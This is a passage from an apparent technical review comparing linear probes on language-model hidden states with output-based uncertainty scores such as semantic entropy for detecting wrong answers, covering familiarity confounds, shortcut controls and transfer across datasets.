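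The overall pattern is still unlikely to be due to chance. Six independent windows would fall in perfect reverse order by chance only once in 720, and the correlation is negative in all 34 combinations of model and dataset. These combinations are not independent either, since the models answered questions about the same items. Even so, the direction of the relation seems fairly secure for instruction-tuned models.

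A rank correlation of −1 doesn't show how much the probe's accuracy changes with uncertainty. $R^2$ could rise from 0.20 to 0.80 across the windows, or only from 0.80 to 0.81. Averaging over thousands of items also hides individual differences. Suppose the probe's average error is 20 years in the most consistent window and 30 years in the least consistent, while individual errors in both range from 0 to 60 years. Average error would rise with uncertainty, but the variance of the answers about one person would be a poor predictor of the probe's error for that person.

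Differences in the range of true values could also affect the result. If a probe's typical error is 50 years and the death years in a window have a standard deviation of 500 years, $R^2$ is 0.99. With the same error and a standard deviation of 100 years, it is 0.75. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, so the range could differ considerably between windows. Ancient figures probably get more varied answers, and including them would widen the range and raise $R^2$ in the uncertain windows, which would weaken the reported correlation. For places, the effect could strengthen the correlation if the uncertain ones cluster in a few regions. Reporting the typical error in years or kilometres for each window would help show how much the range affects the result.

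### Familiarity as a common cause

A model may answer inconsistently about an obscure person because its training data contained little text about them, and a probe may fail on that person for the same reason. Uncertainty and poor probe performance would then be correlated even if neither affected the other.

There is good evidence that familiarity affects answers. *ComparisonQA* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 283,455 multiple-choice questions that each apply to both a well-known and a little-known item, such as two universities, so the wording stays the same. For Llama 3 8B Instruct without worked examples, accuracy fell from 81% on the well-known items to 69% on the little-known ones, and perplexity rose from 78 to 117. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell, from 94% to 86%, so the effect is not limited to small models.

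*Information Anxiety* appears to point the other way.

*Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that responses to reworded questions vary more for popular subjects. But it measures variation in the answers' F1 scores, which reflect word overlap with the reference answer. If a model gives ten different wrong answers about an obscure person, all ten can score 0, in which case the measured variation is also 0. The result therefore doesn't show that answers about obscure subjects are more consistent.

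Familiarity also seems to affect linear probes. Gurnee and Tegmark found that their probes did worst on New York City, with an $R^2$ of 0.36 for Llama 2 70B compared with 0.91 for places around the world, and attribute this to the obscurity of many of the city's places. In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) trained ridge probes on the same world dataset and found that they located places more accurately when the name of the country appeared more often in the training text. The correlation was mild, perhaps because how often a country is named is a crude guide to how often the text mentions a particular town.

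In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied a related kind of linear structure. They approximated the model's step from a subject to an answer, such as from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet", with a linear function of the subject's hidden state. They then tested whether edits based on this function could change the model's answer, for example to "guitar". Across types of fact, the success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer appeared together in the training text.

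Experiments that control what a model learns give more direct evidence. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model encodes facts linearly in the hidden state for a name only if the training text presents those facts in varied wordings or orders. Without this variation, the model can still memorise the text, but the facts are hard to extract through questions. Varying the training text can therefore affect both probing and answering, though the experiments concern whether the model can answer at all, not how much its answers vary.

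Wang and colleagues sorted items by uncertainty alone, so their correlations could largely reflect how familiar the items are. A better test would compare items with similar numbers of Wikipedia page views, which Gurnee and Tegmark used to filter out obscure places and artworks. If the correlations disappeared, uncertainty could still be a convenient way to predict which facts are hard to probe, but the explanation based on the number of features would have less support.

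### When probing and answering come apart

The window experiment appears to have no published replication, but several results show that a model's answers and a fact probe's performance can diverge. Wang and colleagues themselves found the stronger correspondence only in instruction-tuned models. In base models, a probe could fit well even when the answers were disorganised and failed to address the question. This agrees with Gurnee and Tegmark's high $R^2$ values, which all come from base models.

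The disorder may have little to do with missing knowledge, because a base model has not learned to follow requests and may respond to "Return the death year of George Washington" with something other than a year. Nakkiran and colleagues got well-calibrated answers from base models, so a suitable prompt can probably make the answers more orderly. Repeating the window experiment with such a prompt would show whether the correlation depends on instruction tuning or only on the model's understanding of the task.

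A probe can also do well without the exact fact. In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025), a linear model trained on the years people started work predicted their birth years better than one trained on the birth years themselves. A death-year probe could similarly rely on the period someone lived in. The language model might represent that period clearly but still give 1826, 1829 and 1831 as the year of death in different answers. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country out of the training data for a location probe on Llama 2 70B, the average error for places in that country rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5. The probe had evidently relied in part on other places in the same country.

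But a model can also answer well about facts that are rare and poorly captured by a linear function. Merullo and colleagues found that OLMo 7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time after seeing a few examples, although edits based on the linear function worked only 44% of the time. The stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training text.

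Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found a large gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy on a task that doesn't depend on familiarity with a person or place. They asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters which of two numbers was larger, with one written in scientific notation (for example, $5.7 \times 10^2$ and 580). Linear probes identified the larger number with 94% to 99% accuracy, but the models' answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time. Although the probes worked well on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, both models almost always chose the second number, whatever the values. This pattern was very consistent, but their accuracy was no better than chance.

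Across the seven models, however, those with better probe performance in the first three layers also tended to answer more accurately. To test whether better internal representations improve answers, Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the task with and without an extra reward for hidden states that a linear probe could use. Average accuracy was 94.8% with the extra reward and 91.6% without it, although Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did slightly worse with it. This supports a causal link between better representations and accuracy, but the training changed the whole model, so the result does not show that the model used the information found by the original probes.

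## How far the two scores agree on which answers are wrong

A correctness probe, unlike a fact probe, scores every answer, so researchers can check whether it flags the same wrong answers as output uncertainty does. The experiments that check this use open models with 0.1 to 14 billion parameters, and their results may not hold for larger models.

### Semantic entropy and a probe on the same questions

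Phillips and colleagues took 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions based on research abstracts) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions rewritten without answer options). Each of four models answered every question once at a temperature of 0.1, and a language model marked these answers. The researchers computed semantic entropy from ten more answers to each question at a temperature of 1. They trained the probe on 700 questions, used 150 to set thresholds and tested on the remaining 150. The probe's input is the hidden state of the last token before the answer begins, so its score, like semantic entropy, applies to the question rather than to a particular answer.

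The table gives the results for TriviaQA. The last column is a calculation explained below.

| Model | Right answers | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, probe | Rank correlation | Rank correlation expected from correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.3% | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
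| Ministral 8B | 71.5% | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Semantic entropy did better for Llama and Ministral, the probe did better for Qwen, and the two tied for Gemma. These gaps are small for a test of this size. The largest gap in the table is 0.073, and randomly resampling the test questions gave AUROCs with standard deviations of 0.025 to 0.045.

On the other two question sets, semantic entropy did better than the probe for all four models on BioASQ and for Llama and Ministral on MedicalQA. Across all 12 combinations of model and question set, it did better in eight, tied in one and did worse in three, two of them with Qwen. Phillips and colleagues note that Xiong and colleagues had also found that entropy-based scores did better than probes on questions that test knowledge.

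The result depends heavily on which output score is used to measure uncertainty. The same probe had a higher AUROC than length-normalised sequence likelihood in 10 of the 12 combinations. On TriviaQA, the average AUROC was 0.646 for the likelihood, 0.801 for the probe and 0.826 for semantic entropy. The probe would therefore usually be the better choice when the model can be run only once per question, and semantic entropy when there is enough compute to generate ten extra answers.

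Dakhmouche and colleagues found the opposite order on TriviaQA, but their probe used hidden states from after the model had answered and evaluated its own answer. Phillips and colleagues used hidden states from before the answer, which probably lowered their probe's accuracy in the comparison but allows a system to decline a question without generating anything.

### What a moderate correlation means

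The two scores agree only in part, with rank correlations of 0.34 to 0.54. If each score were used to pick the riskiest fifth of the answers for checking, the two selections would share 36% to 47% of their answers, assuming the scores followed a joint bell curve with these correlations. Two unrelated scores would share 20%.

Some agreement is inevitable, because both scores tend to rank right answers above wrong ones. It is possible to work out how much agreement this alone would produce. Suppose the two scores had nothing else in common, so that they were unrelated among the right answers and also among the wrong ones. A score with an AUROC of $A$ places right answers higher than wrong ones by $A - 0.5$ of the length of the list, on average. If $q$ is the share of answers that are right, the rank correlation between the two scores would be

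$$\rho = 12\, q(1-q)(A_1 - 0.5)(A_2 - 0.5)$$

where the 12 comes from the variance of evenly spaced ranks. For Gemma, this is 12 × 0.556 × 0.444 × 0.252 × 0.252, or 0.19. Even two perfect scores would have a correlation of only 0.75 if half the answers were right, since they could order the right answers differently.

All four measured correlations are higher than this, by 0.14 to 0.30. With 150 questions, chance could easily move each one by 0.07, and the many tied entropies raise the expected values slightly. The excess is therefore uncertain for any single model except perhaps Ministral, but it is positive in all four, which suggests that the two scores share something besides correctness. A likely candidate is the question's apparent difficulty. The scores would then share some of their mistakes, because an obscure name could raise both risk scores even when the model answers correctly,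 and a familiar one could lower both when the answer is wrong.

Shared mistakes limit the gain from combining the two scores. If the scores were independent and normally distributed among the right answers and among the wrong answers, their best combination would have an AUROC of 0.83 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The combinations that Phillips and colleagues trained reached 0.785 for Gemma and 0.910 for Qwen.

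### Answers with zero entropy

The two scores differ most clearly on questions where all ten sampled answers agree, as happened for many of Qwen's right and wrong answers on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy can't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones in these cases, but the probe partly can.

Ties limit AUROC, because each tied pair of a right and a wrong answer counts as half. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones have zero entropy. Then 24% of all such pairs are tied, and the AUROC cannot exceed 0.88 even if entropy orders every other pair correctly. A probe that orders three quarters of the tied pairs correctly would add 0.06, which is close to the 0.066 that the probe added to semantic entropy for Qwen on TriviaQA.

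The ties matter even more for a system that should answer only when it is very likely to be right. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are right and 40 are wrong. With the same shares as before, the zero-entropy group contains 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones. A system that uses an entropy threshold has to accept all of this group or none of it, so even the strictest threshold can't get its error rate below 20%. Phillips and colleagues call this a "risk floor" and say it explains why Ministral failed to meet strict error targets on BioASQ. The methods that included the probe had a lower floor.

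### When combining the scores helps

Adding the probe to semantic entropy raised the AUROC in five of the 12 cases: all three question sets for Qwen, and TriviaQA and MedicalQA for Gemma. For Llama and Ministral, adding the probe lowered the AUROC on every set. How much a probe helps therefore seems to depend more on the model than on the subject of the questions.

Adding the probe raised AUROC on all three question sets for sequence likelihood but not for semantic entropy, although Phillips and colleagues describe the gains as consistent across the sets. The average AUROC of sequence likelihood on TriviaQA rose from 0.65 to 0.81. For semantic entropy, the average over the four models rose from 0.826 to 0.839 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.760 to 0.744 on BioASQ and from 0.702 to 0.691 on MedicalQA.

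The combination looks better on the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to the answers with the highest risk scores and is high when most of those answers are wrong. On average, this area rose from 0.732 to 0.767 on TriviaQA, from 0.771 to 0.783 on BioASQ and from 0.880 to 0.889 on MedicalQA. The last two gains are small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers also set thresholds to meet target error rates between 5% and 30%, and measured how far the actual error rate was from the target. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the average gap fell from 0.215 with semantic entropy to 0.057 with the combination. For Qwen, where the AUROC improved the most, the gap rose from 0.045 to 0.077. A higher AUROC does not guarantee a smaller gap at strict thresholds, where few answers pass and a handful of errors can change the error rate substantially.

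MedicalQA was the clearest exception. Adding the probe widened the average gap from 0.41 to 0.49. The models answered only 17% to 23% of these questions correctly, so the 700 training questions gave the probes 120 to 165 right answers to learn from. Ministral's probe was barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.569, and adding it caused the largest fall in AUROC of the 12 cases. But Gemma, with the fewest right answers, had its largest gain here, from 0.701 to 0.789, so a shortage of right answers can't be the whole explanation. Each test set had only about 30 right answers, so some of these differences are probably noise.

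A small neural network did no better than logistic regression at combining the scores. A more cautious method would rank answers by semantic entropy and use the probe only to break ties. This could lower the AUROC only if the probe did worse than chance among the tied answers, so it would avoid most of the loss seen with Ministral. It would still let the system separate the answers in the zero-entropy group.

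### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that tend to draw confident wrong answers, and it provides correct and incorrect reference answers for each question. *The Confidence Manifold* supplied these answers to 11 models of 0.1 to 14 billion parameters and trained linear probes on the hidden state of each answer's last token to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on questions not used in training.

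The researchers also report output-based scores for four of the models. The table includes contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that uses hidden states but no correctness labels.

| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | CCS | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (0.1B) | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium (0.4B) | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
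| Qwen2 7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The output-based scores range from 0.44 to 0.64, and the probe scores from 0.80 to 0.94. The P(True) figures for the two GPT-2 models mean little, because these 2019 models were not trained to follow instructions and so can't be expected to judge an answer on request. The figures for the two 7-billion-parameter models are more informative.

*The Confidence Manifold* gives two P(True) figures for Qwen2 7B on TruthfulQA, 0.64 in the main comparison and 0.477 in a second run on 500 questions. It doesn't explain the difference, which is much too large to be sampling error. The prompt or the choice of answers may have differed. The probe's lead is large either way, about 0.30 or 0.45. But the lower figure is also the basis for a claim that the model's confidence is negatively related to correctness on these questions, and 0.477 is too close to 0.5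 to support that.

In the second run, asking Qwen2 7B whether a supplied answer was correct worked about as well as classifying its hidden states, except on misconceptions. On three ordinary question sets, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.952 for school science questions, 0.931 for factual claims and 0.925 for common-sense questions. A simple classifier that compares each hidden state with the averages for correct and incorrect answers had 0.967, 0.963 and 0.914.

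The researchers conclude that probes have an advantage over output-based methods only on misconceptions. However, they tested ordinary questions with only one model and one output-based score, P(True), which does not measure how much the model's answers vary. The test therefore doesn't show that semantic entropy would also have matched the hidden states.

### Supplied answers and sampled answers

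The comparison with semantic entropy on TruthfulQA has a further problem. The probe scores a supplied answer, such as "Canberra" or "Sydney", while the researchers computed semantic entropy from five answers per question that the model itself sampled at a temperature of 0.7. If they then gave this entropy to both supplied answers, the right and wrong answers would have identical sets of scores, and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

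The reported AUROCs are 0.55 to 0.60, so the calculation must have been different. In the appendix, the average entropy is 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, but a question-level score would have equal averages across matched pairs. These averages may refer to answers that the model generated and the researchers then marked. In that case, the probe and semantic entropy were tested on different answers, and their AUROCs are not directly comparable. The description of the method omits how the researchers matched entropies to answers.

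The averages support the general point about misconceptions. If one of five sampled answers differs from the rest, the entropy based on shares is 0.50 nats, so averages of 0.060 and 0.115 indicate that the model's sampled answers to a question nearly always matched, whether they were right or wrong. The low temperature and small number of samples will have helped keep these averages low.

A fairer output-based score to compare against would be the probability the model gives to each supplied answer, because it can differ between "Canberra" and "Sydney". The researchers list this score among their baselines but leave it out of the main comparison.

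*The Confidence Manifold* includes one test of how much supplied answers inflate a probe's score, using multiple-choice common-sense questions that Qwen2 7B answered with a letter. A classifier based on hidden states had an AUROC of 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on the model's own. Part of this drop may come from training the classifier only on supplied answers, and part from the model's own errors being harder to detect. The paper doesn't report an AUROC for the 300 free-form answers generated for TruthfulQA, because the two automatic marking methods agreed too poorly.

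Another possible shortcut on TruthfulQA is to recognise widely repeated statements, since most of the incorrect answers are popular sayings or beliefs. The researchers tested simpler shortcuts. A classifier that used only answer length had an AUROC of 0.54, and a probe trained on the original answers still scored 0.926 on new questions when the answers began with phrases such as "Simply put". Neither test rules out that the probe recognises popular beliefs. Such a shortcut would fit with the poor transfer of probes trained only on TruthfulQA.

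### Hesitant and confident errors on ordinary questions

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* gives some idea of how common confident errors are on ordinary questions. It uses 4,000 factual questions from PopQA about people, places and works that range from famous to obscure. For each question, three instruction-tuned models each gave one answer by greedy decoding and five sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and they could reply "I don't know".

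The researchers sorted the questions by these six answers. If the greedy answer was wrong but at least one sample was right, they treated the right answer as reachable. If none of the six was right, they called the error uncertain when at most two samples repeated the greedy answer, and confident when at least four did.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer right | 845 | 472 | 644 |
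| Greedy answer wrong, right answer reachable | 71 | 33 | 35 |
| Uncertain error | 180 | 123 | 328 |
| Confident error | 259 | 83 | 576 |

The table leaves out abstentions, which make up 57% to 78% of the greedy answers, and errors that exactly three samples repeated. Confident errors outnumber uncertain ones for Llama and Gemma. The option to abstain probably raises the share of confident errors, because "I don't know" replaces guesses more often than it replaces wrong answers that the model gives consistently. The low temperature also makes repeated answers more likely. Even so, confident errors also occur on questions that weren't designed to produce them.

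The output-based score in this experiment is the entropy of the first answer token. The researchers set a threshold that about 10% of the right answers exceeded. At this threshold, entropy flagged most of the uncertain errors (78% for Llama, 63% for Qwen and 88% for Gemma) but missed most of the confident ones, flagging only 22%, 24% and 41%.

The probe had a similar weakness. With its threshold set the same way, it flagged uncertain errors more often than confident ones by 28 percentage points for Llama, 32 for Qwen and 21 for Gemma. The gaps for entropy were 56, 39 and 47 points. Both kinds of error had the same label in the probe's training data, since neither has a right answer among the six. The probe's lower scores for confident errors suggest that their hidden states look more like those of questions the model answers correctly. This agrees with Orgad and colleagues, whose probes were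 poor at recognising errors that a model repeats consistently.

Entropy is better at separating uncertain errors from confident ones almost by definition, because the researchers defined the two groups by how often the sampled answers repeat, and first-token entropy measures the spread of the same output distribution. This result confirms that one measure of output uncertainty predicts another. It shows little about detecting errors, since both groups contain only wrong answers.

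The probe was better at a different task, separating errors with a reachable right answer from those without one. It outperformed entropy for Llama and Gemma on wrong answers alone, and for all three models when abstentions were included. This task was also the closest to the probe's training, because the training labels recorded whether any of the six answers was right.

Three features of the data weaken this second result. There are only 33 to 71 wrong answers with a reachable right one. Five samples also often miss a right answer that the model sometimes gives. If the model gives the right answer with probability 0.15, all five samples will miss it 44% of the time. Finally, abstentions account for 68% to 92% of the questions labeled as having no right answer in the training data, so the probe may have learned mainly to predict when the model will say "I don't know", a response it can give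 with very low entropy.

The three models' confident errors overlap a lot. Of Qwen's 83 confident errors, 63% were also confident errors for Gemma and 53% for Llama, although confident errors make up only 14% of Gemma's questions and 6% of Llama's. Shared misconceptions in the training text could explain this, but so could mistakes in the marking. The researchers compared each answer with a list of accepted names. If a valid answer is missing from the list, every model that has learned it will give it consistently and be marked wrong each time. An uncertainty score should not flag such an answer. Checking a sample of the confident errors by hand would show how many are real.

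### What labels contribute

A probe's lead may come from its training labels, which most uncertainty scores do not use, and not from the hidden states.

Using correctness labels to fit a logistic regression on a single uncertainty score, such as entropy, can greatly improve its calibration but doesn't change the ranking of answers or the AUROC. A probe can make far more use of the same labels because it weights thousands of numbers. For example, it can learn that a particular model tends to get birth years wrong, while entropy contains no information about the subject of a question. A fair comparison would test the probe against a method that combines several output-based measurements, perhaps with the text of the question, and learns from the same labels.

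The results so far suggest that labels are only part of the explanation. Semantic entropy uses no labels, yet it beat the labelled probe in eight of the 12 comparisons by Phillips and colleagues, though it needed ten extra answers per question. CCS also works without labels, by searching the hidden states for a direction along which an answer and its opposite get opposite scores. On TruthfulQA, CCS had an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral 7B, compared with 0.55 for the best output-based score and 0.92 for the labelled probe. CCS thus kept most of the probe's lead over the output-based score on that model. For Qwen2 7B, CCS had 0.80, about halfway between P(True) at 0.64 and the probe at 0.94. But CCS has the advantage of learning from contrasting pairs of answers, which a user does not have when a model gives a single answer, and the method alone doesn't determine which end of its direction means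 "true".

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, used the same labels for both scores. They studied whether a model's confidence in the right answer to a physics problem changes when an irrelevant detail changes, rather than whether the answer is correct. In one problem, an object with a mass of 2 kg moves at 6 m/s, and the text also gives the area of the laboratory floor. Qwen2.5 7B correctly calculated a kinetic energy of 36 joules whether the floor area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres, but the probability it gave this answer was 2.8 times lower with 80 square metres than with 10.

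The researchers wrote 155 problems of this kind in four versions each, and used algebra software to prove that the changes could not affect the answer. They called a problem sensitive if the log-probability of the right answer was at least 0.5 nats lower in any other version than in the first. Half of the 140 problems in the main test were sensitive for Qwen2.5 7B, and 23% were sensitive for Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained a probe to predict sensitivity from Qwen's hidden states at the end of each problem, and a second classifier to predict the same labels from token entropy.

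The probe had an AUROC of 0.760 and the entropy classifier 0.727. Mishra and colleagues compared the two methods on many resamples of the problems and concluded that they performed about equally well. With 70 sensitive and 65 stable problems, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, so a difference of 0.033 could easily be due to chance. The comparison may also slightly favour the probe, because 0.760 is the highest result among Qwen's 28 layers. A probe that used only one version of each problem had an AUROC of 0.747. A classifier based on the words of the problem had 0.651, so both methods used information that the wording did not easily provide.

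The probe's probabilities were slightly more accurate than those of any other method. Their average squared error was 0.204, compared with 0.214 for the next best method. Always predicting 50% would give 0.25. The comparison is fair because the entropy score was also trained in a way that could calibrate it.

A similar tie might not occur if the target were correctness. A problem can be sensitive even if the model answers all four versions correctly, as the floor-area example shows. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.760 to 0.738 when Mishra and colleagues removed the part of its signal that a correctness probe could explain. Sensitivity is also defined by changes in output probabilities, so it could be easier than correctness to predict from token entropy.

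## Whether a probe's signal carries over to new subjects and longer tasks

Most of the comparisons so far tested a probe on questions similar to those it was trained on. A probe can do well on such a test just by learning which kinds of question the model gets wrong. If the hidden states contain a general estimate of an answer's reliability, a probe that detects it should also work on new subjects, such as medicine or arithmetic. Entropy is a natural baseline because it needs no training questions, although its link to error can also vary by subject.

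Whether a probe transfers to new questions doesn't by itself show whether the model has a general estimate of its own correctness. If a cue specific to the training questions predicts the labels slightly better than that estimate, the probe may learn the cue and fail to transfer. A probe can also transfer when the model has no such estimate, if some simple property, such as how famous a person is, predicts errors on both sets of questions. Researchers therefore add controls that test for particular shortcuts.

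### Testing for shortcuts

Hewitt and Liang proposed one control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes on labels assigned to words at random. A probe that predicts these labels well must be memorising each word's label, so its success on real labels shows little about what the hidden states represent.

One way to test a correctness probe is to shuffle the marks for right and wrong answers before training. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) did this in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, using four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The AUROC fell to an average of 0.488 over all layers. But their main results mostly use whichever layer did best on each test set. Choosing layers that way raised the average for shuffled marks to about 0.56 and the highest value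 to 0.62, so an AUROC of 0.60 in this study is weak evidence of any signal.

A probe may also take the shortcut of predicting correctness from the text of the question alone. Researchers can test for this with classifiers that see only that text. On TriviaQA, such classifiers did better than the probe in most of the comparisons by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. Researchers can remove the shortcut by pairing every question with both a right and a wrong answer, as the medical study does, because the question alone then gives no clue to which answer is right.

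The wording of the supplied answers can still reveal which ones are correct. In the medical study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the answers from an exam and tended to make the right ones longer. Word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten answers, compared with 0.775 for the probe on answers in textbook style. When the researchers trained and tested the probe on the original exam options, its AUROC was 0.653, while word count scored only 0.52. The length cue probably accounts for part of the difference between the probe's two scores, though the original options may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

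Popularity is a more awkward shortcut because obscurity really does cause errors. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions about famous people correctly and 30 of 100 about obscure ones. A probe that detects only fame has an AUROC of 0.81 on all 200 questions, but 0.5 within each group. Computing the AUROC separately for items of similar popularity would reveal the problem. The medical study includes a rough version of this check. The probe did at least as well on rare diseases as on common ones in all 16 combinations of model and writing style. Only 38 of the 500 questions concerned rare diseases, too few to measure the size of the difference reliably, but the probe's success evidently doesn't depend on well-known diseases.

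### Training on one dataset or several

*The Confidence Manifold* tests whether probes transfer among five datasets, which cover misconceptions, school science, common sense, factual claims and invented answers. Probes trained on a single dataset had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on the others. Training on several datasets together raised the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least 1 billion parameters.

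The improvement doesn't show that all five datasets share one signal. Suppose correctness on science questions shows up along a direction $u_1$ in the hidden states, and correctness on misconceptions along an unrelated direction $u_2$. Joint training can simply add them:

$$(u_1 + u_2) \cdot h = u_1 \cdot h + u_2 \cdot h$$

If science answers vary mainly along $u_1$ and misconceptions mainly along $u_2$, this sum ranks both sets well. A hidden state with thousands of numbers can contain many such directions. Training on four datasets and testing on the fifth would be a stronger test.

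Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got much better transfer from a single training set. They trained their question-only probe on TriviaQA and applied it to five other datasets without retraining. The table shows how much higher the probe's AUROC was than the best baseline's across the six models. The baselines are the model's stated confidence and the two text classifiers, which were also trained on TriviaQA.

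| Test set | Example | Lead of the probe in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Birth years | In what year was Thabo Mbeki born? | 0.10 to 0.22 |
| Cities | In which country is Hungerford? | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| Olympic medals | Which country won a given event in 1948? | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Simple arithmetic | What is 5 plus 2? | 0.28 to 0.39 |
| GSM8K | School maths problems in several steps | No method worked well |

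These figures are the probe's leads over the baselines, not its AUROCs. The large lead on arithmetic may be due in large part to weak baselines, since a text classifier trained on trivia is unlikely to work on arithmetic. The leads on the three factual sets are better evidence that the probe uses more than the wording of trivia questions.

The probe could still be detecting mainly how familiar the subject is, as its scores for birth years suggested. The three factual sets all ask about a named person, place or event, and short sums are common in training text. Familiarity would also fit the probe's failure on GSM8K, where the wording is familiar and the difficulty lies in the calculation. Its AUROC on GSM8K stayed near chance however many trivia questions the researchers trained it on.

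### Several directions that predict correctness

In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained a separate probe on each of 16 datasets, covering factual questions, common sense, science, maths and code. They used nine open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They call the directions "uncertainty" vectors, but they labelled each answer by whether it matched the reference, so these are correctness probes in the sense used here.

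Most probes predicted correctness better than chance on their own dataset and did little better than chance on the others. To compare the directions themselves, Cohen and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between pairs of them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

This measure is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all pairs were close to 0. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models represent several largely independent types of uncertainty.

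Low cosine similarity between two probes does not by itself show that they contain different signals, because a probe fitted to limited data also picks up noise. Suppose two probes contain the same signal vector, and each adds its own unrelated noise vector three times as long. Their cosine similarity is only 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Comparing probes trained on two halves of one dataset would show how much of the difference is due to noise.

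The poor results on other datasets are better evidence, but Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy, which depends on a threshold as well as on the ranking. If a probe gives three right answers scores of 5, 6 and 7 and three wrong answers scores of 2, 3 and 4, its AUROC is 1. If the threshold it learned on another dataset is 10, it classes all six answers as wrong and its accuracy is 0.5. The medical study suggests this problem is common. For Llama 3 8B, the best threshold for the probe's score was 0.64 on textbook-style questions, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on colloquial questions. Some of the failures Cohen and colleagues report could therefore be due to the threshold, and AUROCs for the same pairs of datasets would show whether they are.

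Probes did transfer between similar datasets. In Qwen2.5 7B, a probe trained on any of three sets of maths problems also predicted correctness on the other two, and probes trained on one set of factual questions often worked on another. The TriviaQA probe's success on cities and birth years is consistent with this. Orgad and colleagues also found that probes transferred only between tasks that require similar skills. The evidence therefore fits a few signals, each useful for a family of questions, better than it fits one general signal or a different one for every dataset.

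### Style, specialty and source of the questions

Two datasets usually differ in several ways, such as subject, style and how the wrong answers were written. The medical study tries to change one of these at a time. It starts from 500 US licensing-exam questions in the MedQA dataset, each with its right answer and one wrong option. Claude rewrote each pair in four styles. A textbook question about the most frequent cause of right-sided heart failure becomes "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in the style of a clinical note. The probed model receives a question with one of the answers and must say whether it is correct. The probe uses the hidden state at the last token of this input, before the model replies.

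The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four models. The MedMCQA questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, and the other questions come from the medical subjects in MMLU.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook style to a patient's style | 0.775 | 0.728 |
| Textbook style to colloquial style | 0.775 | 0.696 |
| Textbook style to clinical notes | 0.775 | 0.631 |
| Seven specialties to eight others | 0.784 | 0.753 |
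| MedQA to medical questions from MMLU | 0.772 | 0.653 |
| MedQA to MedMCQA | 0.776 | 0.561 |

The probe's performance fell little when the specialty changed, so it had not just learned which branches of medicine the model knows. Mishra and colleagues also conclude that the probe largely withstands a change of style, with an average loss of 0.095, but loses more when the dataset changes. However, they chose the layer differently in the two tests, using the layer that did best on each style but keeping the layer that had done best on MedQA for the new datasets. When they kept the MedQA layer for the styles too, the average loss rose to 0.160, more than the loss of 0.12 on MMLU. The 0.160 figure is more relevant in practice, because someone who trains a probe on textbook questions would have to fix the layer before seeing any colloquial ones.

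Much of the apparent 0.21 loss on MedMCQA may come from the change from answers written by Claude, which the probe trained on, to the exam's own options. When the researchers rewrote 100 of the questions in the style of MedQA and left the answers unchanged, the AUROC did not improve (0.559, compared with 0.561). They infer that the problem lies in how the exam's wrong options are written. But when Claude rewrote the answers too, the same probe reached 0.727. In the training data, Claude had made the right answers longer. The original MedMCQA options lack this cue, since word count has an AUROC of only 0.52 on them. The researchers argue that length doesn't affect their comparisons because they built all the inputs by the same procedure, but they didn't build the original MedMCQA options that way.

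A small test suggests that the probe detects more than length. It uses 84 medical questions that members of the public posted online, each with a true claim from a doctor's reply and a false version that differs by only a few words. Word count barely separates the true claims from the false ones (AUROC 0.51). The probe reached 0.695 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.680 for Llama 3 8B, but only 0.606 and 0.542 for the two smaller Gemma models.

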